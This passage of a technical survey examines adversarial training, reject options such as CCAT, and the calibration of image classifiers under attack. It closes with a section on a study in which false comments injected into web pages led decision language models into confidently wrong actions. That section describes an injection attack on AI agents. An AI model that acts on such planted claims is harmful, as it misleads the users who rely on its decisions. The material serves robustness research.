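On MNIST and CIFAR-10, CCAT does worse than ordinary adversarial training under the attack used in training, but better under most other attacks. The clearest case is MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.4, where adversarial training fails on every image and CCAT fails on about one in eight. This fits the diagnosis that ordinary adversarial training leaves confident mistakes just outside its training budget. But CCAT failed almost completely on CIFAR-10 when the budget was doubled.

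CCAT's Euclidean results, which look like its best, can't be right as they stand. Each image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that changes each value by at most 0.03 has a Euclidean length of at most 0.03 × √3,072 = 1.66. The Euclidean budget of 2 therefore allows every perturbation that the training budget allows, and an attacker with more options can't do worse. CCAT's robust error on CIFAR-10 should be at least about 65%, even allowing for the way rejection enters the formula, but the reported figure is 52.2%, and on SVHN it should be at least 38%, but the reported figure is 29.0%.

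The Euclidean attacks must have missed confident mistakes that the other attacks found. CCAT may still be ahead of adversarial training here, since 65% is well below 98%, but the size of its lead is unknown. In the same experiments, two separate detectors of adversarial examples show the same inconsistency on CIFAR-10, while the adversarially trained networks do not. The Euclidean attacks therefore seem to have worked less well against defences that reject images.

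Larger adversarially trained networks also did much better than CCAT under the training attack on CIFAR-10. The network published by Mądry and colleagues had a robust error of 45.1%, and one trained with TRADES, which penalizes differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images, had 43.5%. The TRADES network had about 46 million weights and the CCAT network about 4 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

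CCAT was also less often confident on images that resemble nothing in the data. Stutz and colleagues started from random noise and searched nearby for an image that the network would accept. On CIFAR-10, this worked on 75.0% of attempts against half-clean adversarial training and never against CCAT. Like ACET, CCAT had low confidence on noise, even though it was trained only on altered photographs.

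### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Rejecting adversarial examples sounds easier than classifying them correctly, because the network only has to notice that something is wrong. Florian Tramèr, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), proves that the difference is limited. Suppose a classifier with a reject option accepts a clean image $x$ and labels it correctly. Suppose it also either rejects or correctly labels every version of $x$ within a distance of ε. Then a classifier without a reject option can correctly label any version $\hat x$ within ε/2:

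1. Search all images within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for one that the original classifier accepts.
2. Give $\hat x$ the label of that image.

The search always finds an image that the original classifier accepts, because $x$ is one such image and lies within ε/2 of $\hat x$. The search may find a different image, but that image is at most ε/2 from $\hat x$ and so at most ε from $x$. By assumption, any accepted image that close to $x$ has the right label.

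A similar argument works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be set to accept an image only if every image within ε/2 of it gets the same label. If an attacker has moved $x$ by up to ε, the point halfway between $x$ and the altered image is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly, so if it accepts the altered image, it labels that image correctly too.

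Leaving computation aside, a reject option therefore only doubles the distance over which a defence can work. But checking every image within ε/2 is far too slow for real networks, so a practical detector could still be easier to build than a practical classifier. Tramèr uses the theorem mainly to check published claims. For most of the detectors he examined, the reported results would imply classifiers far more robust than any that researchers had trained, so the tests were probably too weak.

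CCAT's result at its training budget passes this check. On CIFAR-10, its robust error after rejection is 68.4% at a budget of 0.03, with a threshold that rejects roughly 5% of clean images. If correct, this implies a classifier with at least 27% robust accuracy at 0.015. That is plausible but not impressive, since the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% at about twice that budget. CCAT adds a reject option on CIFAR-10 but doesn't overcome the difficulty that limits adversarial training.

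### Attacks that leave the answer alone

Robust error after rejection counts only mistakes on images the network accepts. But a refusal may be enough for an attacker who wants, for example, to stop an automatic system from working, and CCAT makes refusals easy to cause. With its threshold of about 0.6 on SVHN, the target for the true class drops below the threshold once a perturbation uses 6% of the budget, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. When robust error is 39.1%, the network may therefore be declining to answer on many of the other 60.9% of attacked images, where an adversarially trained network would have given the right label.

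*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) turns this into a general attack called ACE, which alters images to corrupt the network's confidence without changing any predicted class. ACE has a white-box version and a version for attackers who can only query the network. The paper tests it on ordinary image classifiers such as ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, not on networks trained with ACET or CCAT.

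Such an attack doesn't change accuracy, so measuring robust accuracy won't reveal it. It could still badly affect someone who relies on a confidence threshold. An attacker can lower the confidence of correct answers until the classifier rejects them, and raise the confidence of mistakes the network already makes on clean images until the classifier accepts them. CCAT trains against perturbations that raise confidence in a wrong class, so it offers some protection against the second change but none against the first.

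## How confident adversarially trained networks are when wrong (2021 to 2026)

ACET and CCAT are designed to lower confidence under attack. Ordinary adversarial training isn't, but it seems to make a network's mistakes less confident anyway, as it did on MNIST in 2014. Later studies measured this effect across many networks. The evidence that adversarial training lowers confidence in wrong answers is fairly good, but the evidence that it improves calibration is much less clear.

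### Easily attacked images are badly calibrated

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a link between vulnerability and calibration in ordinary networks. For each test image, they used a multi-step attack to search for the perturbation with the smallest Euclidean length that would change the network's answer. They sorted the images by this length into ten equal groups and measured accuracy, confidence and ECE on the unaltered images in each group.

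Average confidence was higher than accuracy in every group on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. ECE was close to zero for the images that needed the longest perturbations, and generally grew as images became easier to attack. ImageNet was a partial exception, because confidence was fairly well calibrated on the images easiest to attack. Qin and colleagues suggested that ImageNet's larger training set had reduced overfitting.

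Some of this pattern is expected. A network usually classifies an image far from the decision boundary confidently and correctly, so the error on a group of such images is usually small. A network should have low confidence on images near the boundary, but ordinary networks are too confident on them.

Qin and colleagues used the finding to improve calibration without training on any adversarial examples. Their method divides the training images into ten groups by vulnerability and gives each group its own amount of label smoothing. After each epoch, it compares confidence with accuracy on validation images of similar vulnerability and adjusts the target for the true class:

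$$t_{\text{new}} = t_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,(\text{conf} - \text{acc})$$

Suppose the network is 90% confident on the most vulnerable validation images but right on only 70% of them. With α = 0.1, the target confidence for such images falls from 100% to 98% for the next epoch, and it keeps falling until confidence matches accuracy. The targets for the least vulnerable images hardly change.

The table compares the resulting ECE on clean images with that of other methods. All the networks have the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10:

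| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.025 | 0.061 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.043 |
| Label smoothing, same for all images | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| Label smoothing by vulnerability | 0.006 | 0.023 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.009 | 0.022 |
| CCAT | 0.024 | 0.080 |

Networks trained with CCAT were no better calibrated than ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10, and were worse calibrated on CIFAR-100. Training a network to have low confidence on attacked images therefore doesn't necessarily make its confidence more accurate on clean ones.

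### Seventy-one robust networks

Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 networks from RobustBench, all trained to resist attacks, with ordinary networks of the same architectures. They trained most of the ordinary networks themselves. These used no extra training data, even when their robust counterparts did, so adversarial training may not explain every difference between the two groups.

They tested each network on clean images, under PGD, and under Squares, an attack that makes random changes and uses only the network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks were highly confident in nearly all their answers, and under PGD they were often more confident when wrong than when right. The robust networks were less confident overall, even on clean images, and less confident in their mistakes than in their correct answers.

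Two robust and two ordinary networks had unusually low confidence in all their predictions. They used two uncommon designs, one that normalizes the features and weights and another that combines three pretrained networks. Their low confidence didn't make them better calibrated, because they were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones.

For anyone using a rejection threshold, it matters most whether right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. Grabinski and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is useless for telling them apart, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to be more confident. They reported it for six CIFAR-10 networks:

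| Architecture | Training | Clean | PGD | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial, modified pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial, learnable activation | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |
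| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

Under PGD, confidence was misleading for the ordinary networks and very informative for the robust ones. This fits the earlier argument about unspent budget. If an attack can barely push an image across a robust network's boundary, the resulting mistake should have low confidence. On clean images, though, confidence distinguished correct from incorrect predictions slightly less well in all four robust networks than in their ordinary counterparts.

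The modified pooling shrinks a network's internal feature maps in a way designed to avoid aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a signal is sampled too coarsely. Grabinski and colleagues trained ten networks with this pooling on FGSM examples for 300 epochs, ten times as many as Wong and colleagues used. These networks were highly confident in their right answers and less confident in their wrong ones, on both clean and attacked images. Single-step training can therefore produce a network whose confidence is informative under a multi-step attack.

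### What the Squares attack shows

Averaged over all the networks, robust training brought no clear advantage under Squares. Ordinary networks could detect their mistakes about as well as robust ones, and on the two CIFAR datasets they were at least as accurate under this attack. Grabinski and colleagues concluded that adversarially trained networks overfit to the gradient-based attacks used in their training and do no better than ordinary networks against unseen attacks.

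But the design of the attack could also explain the confidence result. Squares changes the image until the label flips and then stops, so, like DeepFool, it tends to produce low-confidence mistakes in any network. This may be why ordinary networks detected them so easily. A gradient-free attack that continued after the label flipped until it had used its whole budget would be a better test.

The accuracy result also seems to depend on how strong the attack was. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, Squares reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 11.5%, but that of a robust ResNet-50 only from 63.9% to 56.6%. If ordinary CIFAR networks really did as well as robust ones under the same kind of attack, the attack on CIFAR was probably much weaker.

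### Calibration errors that don't add up

Grabinski and colleagues also reported the average ECE of the CIFAR-10 networks:

| Images | Ordinary networks | Robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| PGD | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Squares | 0.66 | 0.21 |

Robust networks have a much lower calibration error in every row, but the 0.67 for ordinary networks on clean images can't be a normal ECE, because most of these networks are about 95% accurate. Qin and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.025 for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, an architecture also included in this study.

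Simple bounds show how large the conflict is. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $o$ the average confidence on wrong answers, and $u$ the average amount by which confidence on right answers falls short of 100%. The usual ECE then satisfies

$$\bigl|(1-a)\,o - a\,u\bigr| \;\le\; \text{ECE} \;\le\; (1-a)\,o + a\,u$$

Grabinski and colleagues give the lower bound, which is the difference between average confidence and accuracy. The upper bound holds because binning predictions can cancel some of their errors but can't add to them. At 95% accuracy, wrong answers contribute at most 0.05 to the upper bound. For an ECE of 0.67, right answers would have to contribute at least 0.62, so the network's average confidence in them would be 35% or less. But the same study found that ordinary networks were highly confident in both right and wrong answers.

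The paper's definition of ECE may explain part of the discrepancy. It raises each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy to a power $p$, averages the results and takes the $p$-th root. With $p$ = 1 this is the usual ECE. As $p$ grows, the result approaches the largest gap in any bin, however few images that bin contains. An accurate network could easily have one small bin with a gap of 0.67. The paper doesn't give the value of $p$ or the number of bins.

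But a large power wouldn't explain the table's PGD figure of 0.68. If an attack makes a network almost always wrong while it remains close to 100% confident, the result should be close to 1 for any power. The CIFAR-100 results add to the doubt. The caption describes the robust networks as having a lower error on all samples, but under PGD they averaged 0.231, compared with 0.216 for ordinary networks. Grabinski and colleagues call ECE meaningless for ordinary CIFAR-100 networks under PGD.

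The absolute values in the table are therefore unreliable, and so is the large calibration benefit they suggest on clean images. The ROC results are better evidence that adversarial training makes confidence more informative under PGD, because they depend only on the order of the confidences, not on the choice of power or bins.

### Less confident mistakes with worse calibration

A network can become less confident in its mistakes and still have a higher ECE. Suppose an ordinary network is 95% accurate on clean images, with an average confidence of 98% when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. By the bounds above, its ECE is between 0.02 and 0.06.

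Now suppose a robust network is 85% accurate, with an average confidence of 75% when right and 50% when wrong. It is far less confident when wrong, but its average confidence is about 71%, well below its accuracy, so its ECE is at least about 0.14. ECE penalizes this underconfidence just as it penalizes overconfidence.

An attack can reverse which of the two networks is better calibrated. If PGD makes the ordinary network wrong on every image at 99% confidence, its ECE is 0.99. If the robust network is still right half the time, at 60% confidence when right and 50% when wrong, its ECE is between 0.05 and 0.45.

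Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They found that robust networks are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

### The result on a broader set of networks

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine measures, including calibration on clean images. They first repeated Grabinski and colleagues' comparison using three older architectures, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2. The ordinary networks had an average ECE of 0.2722 and the adversarially trained ones 0.0876, which seemed to confirm that adversarial training improves calibration.

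They then compared 11 pairs that also included newer designs, such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers. The average calibration error was 0.0056 for ordinary networks and 0.0068 for adversarially trained ones, a small difference in the other direction. A difference this large would occur by chance more than one time in ten. Across all 326 classifiers, robustness did not correlate significantly with calibration error. Hesse and colleagues attributed the conflicting results to the narrow choice of networks in the earlier work.

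But the two comparisons also used different measures, so 0.0056 can't be compared with 0.2722. The figures for the three architectures are ECE. Those for the 11 pairs are the geometric mean of ECE and adaptive calibration error, which is calculated separately for each class, using confidence ranges adapted to the data. With a thousand classes, the adaptive error is usually tiny, which makes the geometric mean much smaller than the ECE. For example, an ECE of 0.04 and an adaptive error of 0.0001 give a geometric mean of 0.002.

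The combined measure reverses the result even for the older architectures. It was 0.0021 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.0037 for the robust one. For WideResNet-50-2, the corresponding values were 0.0023 and 0.0027. So adding newer architectures can't be the only reason for the reversal.

Another reproduction in the same paper suggests a further cause. It compared ordinary versions of five ResNets, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with versions trained by longer, more modern recipes. The ordinary versions had an average ECE of 0.0396, which adds up to 0.198 across the five. If the first reproduction had used the same ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, WideResNet-50-2 would have needed an ECE of at least 0.62 to bring the average of the three up to 0.2722, which is implausibly high for a network with such a low combined error.

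The most likely explanation is that the two reproductions used differently trained versions of the same architectures. This difference could decide the result, because if ordinary networks had an ECE of about 0.04, the robust networks' 0.0876 would be roughly twice as high, and adversarial training would appear to harm calibration on clean images.

Training recipes can have effects of this size. In the comparison of the five ResNets, two of the modern recipes raised ECE from 0.0396 to 0.0845 and 0.1025. These recipes combine several changes, including heavier augmentation and a different loss. An ordinary ResNet-50 may therefore be well or badly calibrated depending on its recipe, even without adversarial training. A fair test would use the same recipe for the ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and report ECE, confidence on right answers and confidence on wrong answers separately.

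Hesse and colleagues measured calibration only on clean images, so their results do not contradict the evidence under PGD. The results mean that adversarial training does not reliably improve calibration on ordinary inputs.

### Attacks on calibration itself

Attacks that change only a network's confidence, such as ACE and those in *Calibration Attacks* (2024), can also raise ECE without changing accuracy.

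The bounds above show how much an attacker could damage calibration in principle. Suppose a ten-class network has 95% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. If an attacker could lower the confidence of every right answer to just above 10%, the network would still choose the right class, but the gap between confidence and accuracy on those answers would be about 0.9. If the attacker also raised the confidence of the mistakes to 100%, ECE would reach about 0.9 with accuracy still at 95%. A real attack has a limited perturbation budget and would usually do less damage.

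Adversarial training partly protects a network against attacks that lower its confidence in right answers or raise its confidence in wrong ones. PGD lowers the probability of the true class even on images where it fails to change the answer, and training on those images with their correct labels raises that probability again. On images the network already gets wrong, training with the correct labels penalizes confidence in the wrong class. CCAT doesn't protect confidence in right answers, because it trains the network to have low confidence on attacked images.

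To measure how well either method resists these attacks, a tester would need to try to lower the network's confidence in its right answers and raise its confidence in its wrong ones. The tester would then need to report how many right answers a confidence threshold rejects and how many wrong answers it accepts.

### Language models and misleading text

Something similar happens in models that read text. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four decision models, which read a page and choose one action from a short list without writing out any reasoning. The models return a probability for each action, and Li and colleagues took the highest one as the model's confidence.

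The tests consisted of 1,440 artificial browser tasks with simple calculations or comparisons. Everything needed for the right answer was on the page. The attacker could add only an outside comment with a false claim, either about the result or about what the numbers meant. The correct answer and the available actions stayed the same. Each cell in the table gives accuracy followed by average confidence:

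| Model | Clean page | False result | False meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 94.79% / 92.99% | 36.81% / 83.37% | 36.60% / 75.99% |
| Jev 1.14 | 96.46% / 95.37% | 80.49% / 86.47% | 27.15% / 79.87% |
| Luna Decisions | 78.96% / 76.61% | 33.75% / 79.35% | 45.00% / 54.79% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 93.61% / 90.36% | 42.99% / 89.29% | 40.35% / 78.96% |

All four models were well calibrated on clean pages, with an average ECE of 0.026. The average rose to 0.367 when the comment gave a false result and 0.361 when it gave a false meaning. The increase varied considerably between models. Jev 1.14 mostly resisted false results, with an ECE of 0.069, but its ECE was 0.528 with false meanings.

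Confidence usually fell under attack, but far less than accuracy did. With false meanings, Jev 1.13 lost 58 points of accuracy and 17 points of confidence. By contrast, confidence did not usually fall in the ordinary image classifiers that Hein and colleagues attacked with PGD.

A confidence threshold of 80% would have missed most of the resulting mistakes. Jev 1.13 answered 1,365 tasks correctly on clean pages but got 867 of them wrong after the comment gave a false meaning. Its confidence was at least 80% in 582 of those cases. In some tests, raising the threshold increased the share of mistakes among the remaining answers.

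Brief reasoning helped more. Li and colleagues compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, a chat model built on the same base, on 48 of the tasks. Both were told to weigh outside claims against the page's records. Luna Decisions answered 38.5% of the attacked versions correctly, and GPT-6 Luna answered 95.8%. GPT-6 Luna averaged about 28 tokens of reasoning per response and took 1.94 seconds on average, compared with 0.29 for Luna Decisions. This comparison concerns accuracy, so it doesn't show whether reasoning makes a model less confident in its remaining mistakes.

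These results are only loosely comparable with those for images. An image classifier's confidence comes from a softmax over its classes, and an attacker with the weights can compute how each pixel affects it. The decision models return probabilities over two to four actions through an interface, and the developers of Jev trained it to make these probabilities match how often its decisions are right. The attack also has no perturbation budget, because a false comment adds new information that anyone can read. A chatbot that writes "I am 90% sure" provides a third kind of confidence, a number generated as part of its text. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such statements can be miscalibrated too, but they did not test these statements under attack.
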